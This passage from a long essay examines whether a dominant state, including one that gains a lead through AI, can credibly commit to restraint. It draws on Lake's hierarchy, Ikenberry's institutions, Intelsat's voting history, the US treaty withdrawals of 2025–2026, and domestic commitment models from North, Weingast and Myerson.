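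| Exchange-rate regime | Four steps, from a floating currency to adopting the dollar | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
| Trade dependence | Trade with the United States as a share of GDP, minus the same shares for the other permanent members of the UN Security Council; never below 0 | Canada |

The first two make up an index of security hierarchy, and the last two an index of economic hierarchy. Lake scales each index so that the highest-ranked country in 1995 scores 1. That was Panama for security and Canada for economics.

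Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, used these scores to test whether subordination brings protection. If it does, subordinate states should need to spend less on their own defence. He found that they spend significantly less relative to GDP, and concluded that states appear to trade some sovereignty for protection.

*Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes, reruns the test on Lake's data and finds what looks like a large effect. It controls for each country's wealth, level of democracy, military capabilities, other alliances and current disputes. It estimates that a country as subordinate as Panama was in 1995 would spend a share of GDP on defence about 77% smaller than a similar country with a subordination score of zero, though the data are compatible with anything from just under 40% to just over 90%. Few countries score as high as Panama did, and at a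 fifth of its score the expected saving is about 25%.

Economic hierarchy made no clear difference to defence spending. Lake's explanation was that either he had measured economic hierarchy badly or economic subordination does not guarantee American protection. In the course notes, the estimated chance that a country starts an armed dispute with another in a given year falls from as much as 8% for countries with little security subordination to below 1% for the few with scores between 2 and 3. Those scores are far above Panama's in 1995.

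These are correlations, and something else may explain them. A country without dangerous neighbours can spend little on defence whoever protects it, and much of the Americas, where American authority is strongest, may be in that position. Lake reports that when he controls for average differences between regions, the effects of hierarchy are typically no longer statistically significant. He argues that hierarchies cluster by region, so this adjustment absorbs much of the effect he is trying to measure. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the data cannot separate American authority from other things the countries of a region have in common.

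Lake also compares South America, where Argentina and Brazil have managed their rivalry under American dominance, with South Asia, where India and Pakistan have not. The comparison gives his argument a little support, although the two pairs differ in much more than their relations with Washington. He acknowledges one clear exception in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which developed into a security organisation only after the United States had withdrawn from Vietnam and the wider region.

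Low defence spending is also weak evidence that the dominant state keeps its promises, because a country it had forced to disarm would spend little too. Lake has more direct evidence, finding that the dominant state is significantly more likely to aid a country in an international crisis if that country is a subordinate. But America tends to put troops and bases where it has its own interests, so it might have defended many of these countries without any bargain.

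### Who makes the bargain?

Lake's later work is largely about who in a country gains from obeying a foreign power. In *Legitimating Power* (2013), he argues that American authority is compatible with democracy if the gains are large or if the subordinate society wants much the same policies as the United States. Otherwise, that authority tends to require an autocrat, and the benefits go mainly to a small elite.

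*Indirect Rule* (Lake, 2024) describes the bargain as one between the dominant state and an allied group inside the weaker one. The group adopts policies that the dominant state prefers, and the dominant state supports the group in return. Lake's slides on the underlying model, *How to Run an Empire* (2020), open with two such allies: Adolfo Díaz, twice president of Nicaragua between 1911 and 1929, and Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor of West Germany. If the allied group is small, it has to rule as an autocracy and the hierarchy is illegitimate. If it is large, it can win elections and the relationship looks voluntary. In this model, the dominant state's support includes resources for suppressing the group's opponents, a narrower service than the social order it provides in Lake's earlier work.

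The political scientist Benjamin Fordham, reviewing the book, finds that this helps explain why countries allied with the United States can be so hostile to it. Foreign support for one faction leaves the other worse off. The arrangement can also burden the dominant state, because its ally may need constant help to stay in power and may draw it into unwanted conflicts. *Protection from Themselves* (McCormack 2015) similarly describes dominant states using aid and threats to keep friendly governments in power, and links the end of such relationships to civil conflict.

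The new version of the theory makes a hegemon's promises look less secure. In the older version, a country that suffers abuse can withdraw its consent. But a government that would fall without foreign support can hardly threaten to give up that support. It may also care more about a promise to keep it in office than about one to share wealth with its people. So the countries best placed to make a hegemon keep its promises are those whose governments could survive a quarrel with it.

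The dominant state's domestic politics also matters. In *International Legitimacy Lost?* (2018), his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, Lake argued that the interests of the United States and its closest allies had been drifting apart for decades. Meanwhile, a populist and economic nationalist coalition was challenging the internationalists who had prevailed in American politics since the Second World War. He saw Donald Trump's presidency as a product of these changes rather than their cause.

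Recent American policy is a problem for the idea that a dominant state will protect its authority because it benefits from having it. Musgrave, in *Dual Collapse*, points out that even a president who only wanted to enrich himself would have had more opportunities to do so by preserving NATO and America's commitments to other rich countries. Yet Musgrave thinks the country has destroyed much of its legitimacy over the past few years, and not through Trump alone. If he is right, a hegemon may fail to restrain itself even when restraint would benefit it. Its leaders may misjudge what they stand to lose, or the losses may fall on people who have no say in the decision.

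### Authority or disguised force?

*The role of international authority in lake's hierarchical "scheme" of world politics* emphasises that Lake's theory depends on consent. But consent is hard to observe. Goodhart (2021) objects that scholars often infer legitimacy from a state's support for an international order, even though the state may support it for other reasons.

Lake's measures are open to this objection. He takes a country's failure to diversify its trade over a long period as tacit acceptance of American influence, but a small economy next to a huge one may have little choice. Panama had the highest security score in 1995, six years after the United States overthrew its ruler, Manuel Noriega, in an operation launched from American bases there.

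Canada had the highest economic score. The United States imposed tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China at the start of Trump's second term to win concessions on drugs and migration, according to *The Postwar Liberal International Order in Transition*. Canada's dependence on American trade exposed it to this kind of pressure whether or not Canadians thought America had any right to apply it.

Lake argues that the ties he measures are more or less discretionary, so keeping them is a form of acceptance. Some governments have cut them. The United States had to leave its bases in Saudi Arabia after the 1991 war, and Mexico withdrew in 2004 from the Rio Pact, the mutual-defence treaty of the Americas. These cases show that subordinates can sometimes refuse, as a theory of restraint requires, but not that the countries that kept their ties did so willingly.

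Lake's account of how hierarchies grow also involves a good deal of pressure. In the early Cold War, the United States got its European allies to comply partly by threatening to rearm West Germany without them. A dominant state can also offer to take one country's side in disputes with its neighbours, which pushes the neighbours to submit as well. At the extreme, it can threaten them with force.

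The reason a state obeys matters, because a hegemon has to limit itself only if it wants consent. People who obey out of fear will obey even an abusive ruler as long as they are afraid.

### What if force becomes cheap?

Lake can be read as saying that a dominant state restrains itself because ruling by consent costs it less than ruling by force. On this reading, the restraint should end when force becomes the less costly option. His work mostly supports this interpretation. *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2015), the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a discussion with Lake in Beijing, reports his view that authority is a cost-effective way to rule. His 2020 slides go further, listing as one of the model's implications that coercion becomes more likely as the dominant state's chance of victory rises or its cost of fighting falls.

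The model places policies on a line from 0, which the opposition in the weaker country wants, to 1, which the dominant state wants. In a simplified version, the dominant state accepts any policy that is at least as good for it as going to war. Suppose that it would win with a probability of 0.6, that winning is worth 1 to it and losing 0, and that fighting lowers its payoff by 0.3 whether it wins or loses. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so it will accept a policy of 0.3. If its chance of winning rises to 0.95 and fighting lowers its payoff by only 0.05, it will accept nothing below 0.9.

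A dominant state may get the terms it wants without fighting, since both sides can gain by settling, as Lake stressed in an interview with IGCC (2025), a research institute at the University of California. But the settlement depends on how a war would go, so the weaker side's terms get worse as the stronger side stands to lose less by fighting.

Lake's cases fit this pattern fairly well. He rates the burden of war on the United States as low in the Caribbean and Central America before 1932 and high in Western Europe after 1945. His model predicts frequent replacement of leaders and occasional coercion in the first region, and more secure local allies in the second. The difference in the burden of war can't be the whole explanation, because Europe's leaders also had more support at home and wanted policies closer to Washington's. Even in the Caribbean, the United States mostly ruled through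 local allies, since that also demanded little of it.

The Soviet Union is a harsher example. It already controlled Eastern Europe as a result of fighting Germany, so ruling the region took much less effort, according to Wikisum's *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, student notes on a 1996 article by Lake. It also had reason to expect disloyalty from countries that feared it more than they feared the West. While the United States chose a looser alliance, the Soviet Union chose an informal empire and extracted considerable resources from the region until 1956.

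In the earlier repeated game, the others' cooperation was worth 10 per period to the hegemon. If it can force them to obey, but doing so uses up 6 of that 10, its outside option is 4, and it will accept limits that reduce its payoff by up to 5.4 per period to keep their consent. If force uses up only 1, it will accept limits that reduce its payoff by up to 0.9.

Obedience can also lose its value. Suppose the hegemon would still lose 6 by using force, but it no longer needs foreign bases or markets, and others' obedience is worth only 1 to it. It won't give up 6 to gain 1, so its outside option is 0, and the largest limit it will accept is again 0.9. Any bigger promise fails in both cases, but the weaker states end up in very different positions. A hegemon that loses little by using force rules them against their will, while one that has no use for their obedience has no reason to rule or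 protect them, and will probably ignore them unless it wants their land or fears what they might become.

Lake does give one reason to think that force can never fully replace consent. He quotes the political theorist Richard Flathman, who wrote that "sustained coercion is impossible without substantial agreement among the members" of an association about its rules. A ruler can punish a few dissidents because most other people go along with it. But that agreement can come from people other than the victims, as it did from Cuba's neighbours. Flathman's claim also seems to depend on rulers needing many people's help, so the need for agreement would give much less protection against a ruler that could enforce its commands without soldiers, officials or local allies.

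## Do international institutions restrain the state that built them?

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, and signed security treaties with Japan and others. In 1945 it could instead have dictated terms to much of the world, or withdrawn as it had after the First World War. The new arrangements gave weaker states votes, regular meetings and procedures they could use to delay American action. The American political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that these institutions limited American power, and that the United States had good reasons to accept the limits.

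### Why a victor might tie its own hands

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, compares winning a great war to receiving a windfall. The old order is in ruins, and the winner suddenly has far more power than before. It can dominate other states, abandon them to their quarrels, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order that they accept and that outlasts the advantage. To build such an order, it has to persuade them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

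A victorious state has a reason to bind itself to rules because its power is probably at its peak. Exhausted and defeated states will recover, so the victor gives up some gains now in exchange for rules that will still favour it when it is weaker. Weaker states get protection when they most need it. But Ikenberry points out that their consent is also puzzling, since they could refuse and wait for a better deal once the leader has declined.

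A simple example shows how both sides can gain. Suppose there are two periods of equal weight, and cooperation is worth 10 in each. Without institutions, resistance and policing use up 2 of the 10, and the two sides divide the remaining 8 according to their power.

| | At the leader's peak | After its decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, without institutions | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Others, without institutions | 1 | 5 | 6 |
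| Leader, with institutions | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Others, with institutions | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The leader gives up 1 at its peak and gains 2 later. It also has a reason to keep the bargain while it is strong, because if it broke the bargain and the others then refused to cooperate, it would get 10 instead of 11. The others have no reason to leave later, because they would get 5 either way.

Now suppose the leader expects its advantage to grow, so that it could take all 8 in the second period. It would then get 15 without institutions, so it would no longer accept a bargain worth 11. The others could offer more, but in the second period the leader would break any bargain that left it less than 8 of the 10. A country that expects AI to widen its lead is in this position.

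Ikenberry argues that a bigger gap in power makes the bargain easier, because a state with a larger lead is better able to give up short-term gains and weaker states have more to fear without an agreement. Both points seem right, but they don't explain why the leader would want the bargain. That depends largely on how it expects the gap to change.

Ikenberry argues that institutions can reassure other states because they become harder to leave over time. Signing a treaty would not be enough by itself. Officials, companies and armed forces plan around institutions, so a state that leaves has to rebuild its own policy as well as its partners' trust. Weaker members also get regular chances to object before the leader acts. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, under which the losers of an election know that their losses are limited and temporary. He calls an international order constitutional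 to the extent that its institutions "limit the returns to power".

He thinks the bargain works best among democracies. Foreign governments can follow a democracy's policy debates in its press and legislature, lobby the people involved, and often see changes coming. A dictator could promise the same restraint, but outsiders would find it harder to tell what he was planning.

### From 1815 to 1945

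Ikenberry finds that leading states relied more on institutions after each of three great wars. After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Britain and its allies agreed to go on consulting each other in peacetime. They had come to believe that the best way to contain a threatening state was to keep it close. But most of these governments were autocracies, and Ikenberry's theory implies that this made their commitments less reliable.

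In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson wanted to go much further with the League of Nations, whose members were to protect one another's territory. The US Senate rejected the treaty, and the United States never joined. Democracy hindered the bargain here, because the openness that makes a leading state's intentions easier to judge also lets its legislature refuse.

Conditions were better in 1945 because America's lead was larger and its main partners were already democracies or became so under occupation. Even so, Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to lock the others in while "leaving itself as unencumbered as possible".

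Ikenberry's best evidence is that, when he wrote, the Western alliance had not decayed after the Cold War, and Japan and Germany had not started balancing against the United States. Many scholars had expected one or the other. By the 1990s the United States led its nearest rival by a wider margin than any leading state had for three centuries, and the Soviet threat that had held the alliance together was gone. He also argues that Western institutions reassured Soviet leaders that the West would not exploit their weakness, which made them readier to accept a united Germany inside NATO.

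Three settlements are a small sample, and much besides institutions changed between them. The Soviet threat had given America's allies another reason to cooperate, so the years after it ended in 1991 are a better test of the institutions' effect. But even those years don't distinguish that effect from the effect of America's own intentions, and Ikenberry's critics concentrated on this problem.

### Can an institution be independent and also bind the strong?

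Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters the next year between Jervis, Nau and Schweller, Henry Nau quotes Schweller's main argument that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". On this view, a strong state can use an institution it controls to bind weaker states, but an institution that nobody controls lacks the power to bind strong ones.

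This argument is close to Hobbes's regress of judges and has the same gap. An institution with no power of its own may still help its members act together, and those members may have power.

Schweller attributes the calm after the Cold War to America's benign intentions. He argues that the other industrial democracies shared its values and did not expect it to attack them, so the institutions lasted because there was peace. Nau finds this a strange argument from a realist, since realists usually expect great powers to expand when they can. He adds that Ikenberry's own theory traces the post-war orders to differences in power and to the kinds of states involved, which makes institutions look more like a result than a cause.

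Glaser (2019) accepts Schweller's conclusion for the cases that matter most, arguing that a powerful state cannot effectively limit its ability to use force when the stakes are high enough. He thinks NATO held together during the Cold War mainly because its members faced a common threat, and that Lake's idea of legitimate authority is not needed to explain it.

Glaser's second objection, that the theory of the liberal order is mostly about relations among its members, matters more for an AI bargain with a rival. The Soviet Union was outside the order, and China and Russia have never fully joined. Evidence that institutions reassured Belgium or Japan is therefore little help in predicting whether they would reassure China. The Soviet acceptance of German unification is a partial exception, though Moscow was also running out of alternatives.

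Ikenberry's original claim is compatible with some of this. He wrote that institutions had established "some measure of restraint", which allows for a leader that sometimes breaks the rules. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry 2019) returned to the argument in light of the Iraq War, China's rise and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order. If a president can mount such an assault, institutions clearly do not make it impossible to break the promise. The theory can still hold that breaking it is slow and damages the country that does so. If the theory claims only that, Ikenberry and Schweller could agree about what happens in an emergency and still disagree about how much institutions matter in the years before it.

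Robert Jervis defended institutions while agreeing with Schweller that leaders will ignore one when they think vital interests are at stake. By the time they face that decision, he argued, the institution may already have changed what they want and what they can do. Civil servants get used to working through it, and interest groups form around it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began with weak procedures for settling disputes, but it increased trade, which increased domestic support for more trade. That support helped make the stronger World Trade Organization (WTO) possible.

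Jervis's most useful point for AI is that institutions can influence which capabilities a state develops. Britain, Germany and the United States did not use chemical weapons against each other in the Second World War, partly because their armed forces had disliked and neglected these weapons between the wars. The weapons were therefore not very attractive when leaders might have been tempted to use them. Jervis notes that this example involves institutions inside states, but he thinks NATO similarly helped keep West Germany from building nuclear weapons by meeting many of its needs for security and status.

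An institution that affects which weapons a state develops can therefore restrain that state later without anyone having to persuade its leaders in a crisis. But Jervis's clearest examples of success involve states other than the hegemon. He thinks America's power and geographical isolation let it resist much of this influence, which is one reason he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

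### Control held back for emergencies

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Randall Stone tries to explain why powerful states join organisations with rules when they will not follow a rule that conflicts with a strong enough interest. He argues that each organisation runs on two systems. The formal system of votes and written procedures generally protects weak states, while the informal system of influence behind the scenes mainly serves strong ones.

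The IMF's executive board represents the member countries, but it is weak and leaves much of the work to a strong management. Stone argues that this gives the United States a back channel through which it can push for an exception when an important country urgently needs a loan, while leaving the ordinary rules alone the rest of the time.

The earlier model of repeated dealings helps explain why weaker members might tolerate exceptions for the leader. Suppose an organisation brings the leader 3 more per period than it would get on its own. With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader would lose 27 in present value if it wrecked the organisation. It will therefore obey a decision that imposes a one-time loss of 20, but defy one that imposes a loss of 40. If the rules allow no exceptions, the second decision may destroy the organisation. If the leader can get its way in such cases, the organisation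 survives and the other members keep their rules in normal years.

The leader may also be tempted to use the back channel when obedience would set it back by only 5. Each time it does, the others have less reason to belong. Stone thinks that such abuse makes an organisation less legitimate and less useful, and that the IMF has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world by favouring American preferences too much. This hurts Washington too, because American law generally prevents the government from responding to foreign financial crises with the speed or money of the IMF. After Mexico's 1995 crisis, Congress restricted the Treasury fund that had been used to lend to Mexico.

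The chance that other members will stop using or supporting the organisation limits how far the leader can abuse it. But they can only threaten this if they have an alternative. Stone wrote in 2011 that only the United States had attractive ways of acting alone, and that European countries could sometimes threaten to leave an organisation if they did so as a group. A poor country that needs an emergency loan can hardly leave the IMF. The leader's room for abuse therefore depends on weak members' outside options as well as its own, and it has a good deal of room when no other member can do without the organisation.

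Stone expected the United States to show more restraint as its power declined, because it would have to work harder to keep these organisations legitimate. By the same reasoning, a leader whose advantage is growing would probably show less.

### Intelsat: a technological leader gives up votes

The United States once gave up much of its formal control of a technology in which it was far ahead. When Intelsat, the international organisation that owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites, began in 1964, the United States held a clear majority of the votes. In 1973 a new agreement limited its share to 40%.

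The research organisation Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States shared its satellite system. It had the technology and money to build one alone, and its allies had not put substantial pressure on it to share. But the Soviet Union was winning the space race, and President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries. An openly American system would have impressed them less. The likely alternative was a network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would have served mainly rich countries.

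The allies did have some leverage. Satellites were useless without ground stations, which other countries had to build or allow on their territory. An international body allocated the radio frequencies, and each country had one vote in it. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that their technology was not good enough.

The terms of the first agreement appear in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Members voted in proportion to their shares of the investment, which the negotiators based on expected use of the system. The United States started with 61.0%, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. Canada had 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%, and the remaining members held less than 10% between them. Newcomers could take up to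 17% in total, reducing everyone else's share in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6%.

| | Interim agreement (1964) | Definitive agreement (in force from 1973) |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0% at first, never below about 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Support needed for major decisions | The largest member's votes plus 12.5 percentage points | At least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors except three |
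| Could the others decide without the United States? | No | Yes, if all but three governors agreed |
| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |

The 12.5-point rule covered fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and the type of satellite, and meant that the United States needed at least some European support. On several urgent matters, though, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5% between them, so the United States could then divide its allies by winning over these three and proceeding without the Europeans. It had insisted on including the three in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who were bargaining as a bloc.

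In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, according to Forethought. This might mean that the Americans took the other members' views into account, or that the other members stopped objecting once they knew they could not win.

To get control quickly, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. All sides expected the American technological lead to shrink and the Europeans' bargaining position to improve. Washington accepted this trade because it cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of a satellite type that could cover the developing world.

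The promise was weaker than it looked because, under the UK Treaty Series text, the interim agreement would continue until something replaced it. Delay favoured the Americans, who wanted to prolong the arrangement. The members aimed to have the new agreement in force by 1 January 1970, but it took effect only in February 1973. The Americans did not stall indefinitely, probably in part because the other members' alternatives were improving. Any member could leave on three months' notice, the Soviet Union had proposed its own system in 1968, and France and Germany were to launch a regional satellite in 1974.

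Under the INTELSAT agreement (1971), no governor on the new board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much of the system their country used. Any excess was split equally among the other governors, which favoured the smaller ones. A governor with the full 40% could still block most decisions, because they needed two-thirds of the votes, but could not block a measure that all but three governors supported. To pass a measure, that governor needed the support of at least three others with almost 27% of the votes between them. The members also agreed on a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the first agreement had ruled out.

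The United States kept a promise that reduced its control, but its partners' leverage was growing. It also shared less than one would infer from the votes. Members received the inventions and technical data from jointly funded work free of royalties, which helped them to become competitors and was, in Justen's terms, a form of power-sharing. But the negotiators excluded launcher technology, which had obvious uses in nuclear missiles. The American armed forces also ran their own satellites. When the end of the Cold War removed much of the original motive, developed countries lost interest in Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

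Forethought presents Intelsat as a promising model for an international project to build AI as capable as the best human experts. It notes that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch company ASML had roles in the chip supply chain that nobody else could fill in 2025. That would give the allies more leverage than the Europeans had in 1964. But the American lead in satellites was expected to shrink, and Forethought accepts that Washington may be less willing to trade away future votes if AI makes it more dominant over time. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce such an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

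### What the United States left in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration tested these theories harder than most of their inventors had expected. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, Donald Trump began withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. An order of 4 February ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Presidential Memoranda Withdraws the US from International Organizations* (2026). In the same order he told the Secretary of State to review every intergovernmental organisation and treaty the country belonged to.

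Trump's resulting memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), directed the government to leave 66 bodies as soon as possible, 31 of them belonging to the UN. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gave the official reason that these bodies operated contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty.

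The list includes many climate and energy bodies, among them the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which countries negotiate about emissions, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science. It also includes the International Law Commission, an Asian anti-piracy agreement, a European centre that studies sabotage and disinformation, and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their arms transfers. Some others are small and technical, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group.

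NATO, the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO and the UN itself are all missing from the list. The United States has a veto in the UN Security Council and enough votes to block the IMF's biggest decisions by itself. Schweller would expect a strong state to keep the institutions it controls, and Ikenberry would expect it to keep the ones around which it has built most of its policy. These are largely the same organisations, so the list is not evidence for one theory over the other.

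Continued membership is also a poor measure of restraint. From 2017 the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new cases. The United States had disabled the part of the organisation most able to rule against it while remaining a member. In 2025 it also imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico, its partners in a trade agreement that Trump had signed in his first term.

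It is harder to establish how much the United States lost by leaving. No organisation could fine it, and it saved its contributions. Three days after the memorandum, Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) judged the symbolic damage obvious but the practical impact hard to measure, partly because the administration was already disengaging from some of these bodies. An institution can withhold little from a member that has already stopped using it. An essay in Foreign Affairs, *Don't Give Up on Global Order*, argued that the American-led order was damaged but not beyond repair, and that Trump's policies were reminding many Americans of what they lose without it. If so, voters at home may impose part of the penalty for leaving, but only after several years.

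Most of the constraints visible in the memorandum are American. For UN bodies, Trump ordered an end to participation and funding "to the extent permitted by law", and he made the whole order subject to the money Congress provides. The international constraints are mainly notice periods. A country that leaves the climate convention, for example, remains a party for a year after giving notice. The eleven months between the review and the list followed the administration's own timetable rather than a notice requirement.

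So the institutions did not stop a determined president from leaving them, at least where he thought the country had little to lose. This is a weak test of what institutions can do where the stakes are larger, because the memorandum did not cover them.

### What an institution adds to leverage

Even an organisation with no power over its strongest member can make the other members' power more effective by helping them notice a breach and agree that it is one. In the earlier worked case, the largest transfer the hegemon would keep making fell from 5.4 to 2.8 when the others noticed only one breach in ten. Inspectors and regular reports could recover most of that difference. But the hegemon often controls some of the information, and it can stop reporting, as the United States did when it decided to leave the arms register.

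Members can also use an institution to coordinate their response, as the German merchants used their organisation to boycott Bruges. When the WTO's appeals body stopped working, the European Union, China and some other members set up a substitute. They could not make the United States accept its rulings, but they kept the system working for their own disputes, so the breach did not spread to every member. A group that can operate without the leader can also exclude it more easily.

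Delay helps because it gives the others time to act. In the worked case, a hegemon that breaks its promise enjoys one last period of full cooperation before they react. If it had to give notice first, they could stop cooperating the moment it stopped paying. The limit on what it could credibly promise would then rise from *δ*(*b* − *v* + *k*) to *b* − *v* + *k*, or from 5.4 to 6. When the hegemon can get 9 on its own, notice raises the limit only from 0.9 to 1, and when the others have no leverage, notice doesn't raise it at all.

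## Can a dominant state be held to its word from inside?

Some people inside a state can hurt its leaders even when no foreign government can, so a hegemon might keep its promises because people at home would punish a leader who broke them. Most of the limits on Trump's withdrawals of January 2026, for example, came from within the United States. Hobbes's sovereign can free himself from any law, but a king who needs Parliament's consent to repeal a law cannot free himself from it alone.

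### A king and his creditors

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, explain how England's government came to keep its promises to its lenders. The early Stuart kings had often cheated them. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years, and the lenders were not repaid until 1628, under his son.

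A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay. But North and Weingast point out that a king at war might lose his throne, so he cares far more about this year's army than next year's loans. In the terms of the earlier worked case, his discount factor falls just when he is most tempted to renege.

In 1688 Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and William and Mary took the throne on new terms. The Crown could no longer change the terms of a loan, raise a tax or dismiss a judge on its own authority. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 lenders formed the Bank of England. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent, and it would have had to stop its own payments if the government stopped paying it.

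English government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688, or 2 to 3% of national income, to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40%. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders didn't trust the new arrangement at once, since the government was still paying 14% on one large loan in 1694. The war with France explains much of the increase in borrowing, because the government needed the money, but it doesn't explain why people were willing to lend it.

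North and Weingast give two reasons why the settlement enforced itself. Parliament's side had removed two kings in forty years, so William had to take the threat of removal seriously. Parliament also gave him enough tax revenue to fight France, so he gained by keeping the bargain. They add that the Crown would probably have won the earlier struggle if it had had a standing army.

### Reacting together

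Parliament could remove a king only if enough people were prepared to act against him at the same time. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats limits on government as a coordination problem among citizens, and *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) starts from a society with one sovereign and two citizens. Suppose, for example, that a ruler can take 3 from one of two groups each year, that he fails if both resist, and that resisting uses up 1 for each group. The group he leaves alone would rather not resist. But if he succeeds, he will pick a victim at random every year, and that group will lose 1.5 a year on average, so it does better to resist now. A ruler who expects both groups to resist takes nothing.

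His best reply is to divide them. If he can persuade one group that he will never take from it, and perhaps gives it some of what he takes from the other, that group has no reason to help the other.

The Stuarts nearly managed this in the 1680s. The Crown rewrote the charters of many towns to shut out the Whigs, its main opponents. Those towns then sent 104 members to Parliament, only one of them a Whig. The Crown's own supporters let this happen, but between 1686 and 1688 James II turned on them too, and they joined the Whigs to remove him. The settlement that followed defined in advance what counted as a breach, which made it easier for people to agree on when to act.

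Dragu and Polborn argue that law can limit a government by shaping what its officials expect of each other. An official told to violate somebody's rights has to guess whether his colleagues will go along. If everyone knows what the law forbids, and knows that everyone else knows it, he has more reason to think they will refuse, so obeying looks riskier.

### Why a ruler might want to be removable

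These accounts explain how subjects can restrain a ruler, but not why he would help them do it. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, gives a reason. A leader needs supporters to win power, and they will fight for him only if they expect a reward afterwards. Once his rivals are dead, he no longer needs most of his supporters, so they have to wonder whether he will reward them. The leading state in an AI bargain has the same difficulty.

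In Myerson's model, rivals fight for control of an island, and each leader recruits captains by promising them an income if he wins. In one example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each side brings 30 captains. The captains will fight only if they expect 2.5 a year each, so the ruler must pay them 75 a year in total and keeps 15. Keeping his promise is worth 100 to him in present value.

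If the leader stops paying and the captains can only refuse to fight for him next time, he keeps the whole 90 until the next challenger arrives and defeats him. Keeping it until then is worth 360, so he would cheat. The captains know this, and he can't recruit anyone. If they can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them, cheating is worth nothing and they can believe him. Myerson calls such a body of supporters a strong court, and a leader does better with one even though it can depose him.

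Supporters who can only withhold their help lose most of their influence when challengers are rare. Myerson proves an upper limit on the share of revenue that a ruler can credibly promise such supporters. With even odds in battle, the limit is 40% if a challenger comes every five years and about 14% if one comes every fifty. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would face hardly any challengers from abroad, so people inside it would need to be able to remove its leader without outside help.

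Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, similarly conclude that legislatures and parties set up by a dictator share power only when the dictator's allies could credibly rebel. Enforcement from inside therefore still depends on someone being able to hurt the ruler, but that person can be a subject, a soldier or a minister.

### Who inside would act for foreigners?

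Parliament protected English property owners because they were represented in it. In Weingast's model, citizens defend each other because any of them may be the next victim. In Myerson's, captains defend other captains, and he says explicitly that the contract that matters is between the leader and his active supporters, not the population. Foreigners belong to none of these groups, so they need somebody inside the state who would suffer from a broken promise or object to it enough to act.

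A state's domestic politics can sometimes protect foreigners who hold the same claim as insiders. Dutch investors bought a good deal of British government debt in the eighteenth century. They had no votes in Parliament, but a default would also have hurt the British holders of the same debt, who had votes.

Many scholars have expected democracies to keep their promises to foreigners more reliably than other states do, even without such a shared interest. Voters may punish a leader for breaking his word, a penalty that political scientists call an audience cost. Outsiders can also follow a democracy's debates, as Ikenberry notes, and a treaty that the legislature has approved has the support of more than one person.

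Some experimental evidence suggests that voters hold leaders to their word. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition that tested whether Americans would punish Donald Trump for making a threat and then backing down. Republicans and Democrats punished him equally. But a hegemon that promises restraint is promising not to use force, and voters may feel differently about a leader who breaks that kind of promise and wins.

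Survey experiments on promises to stay out of a conflict have given mixed results. Levy and colleagues (2015) and Quek (2017) found that people disapproved of leaders who broke such promises. Takei and Paolino (2023) repeated the 2015 study and did not find the effect. Patell and Guest cite a later experiment by Takei, who concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

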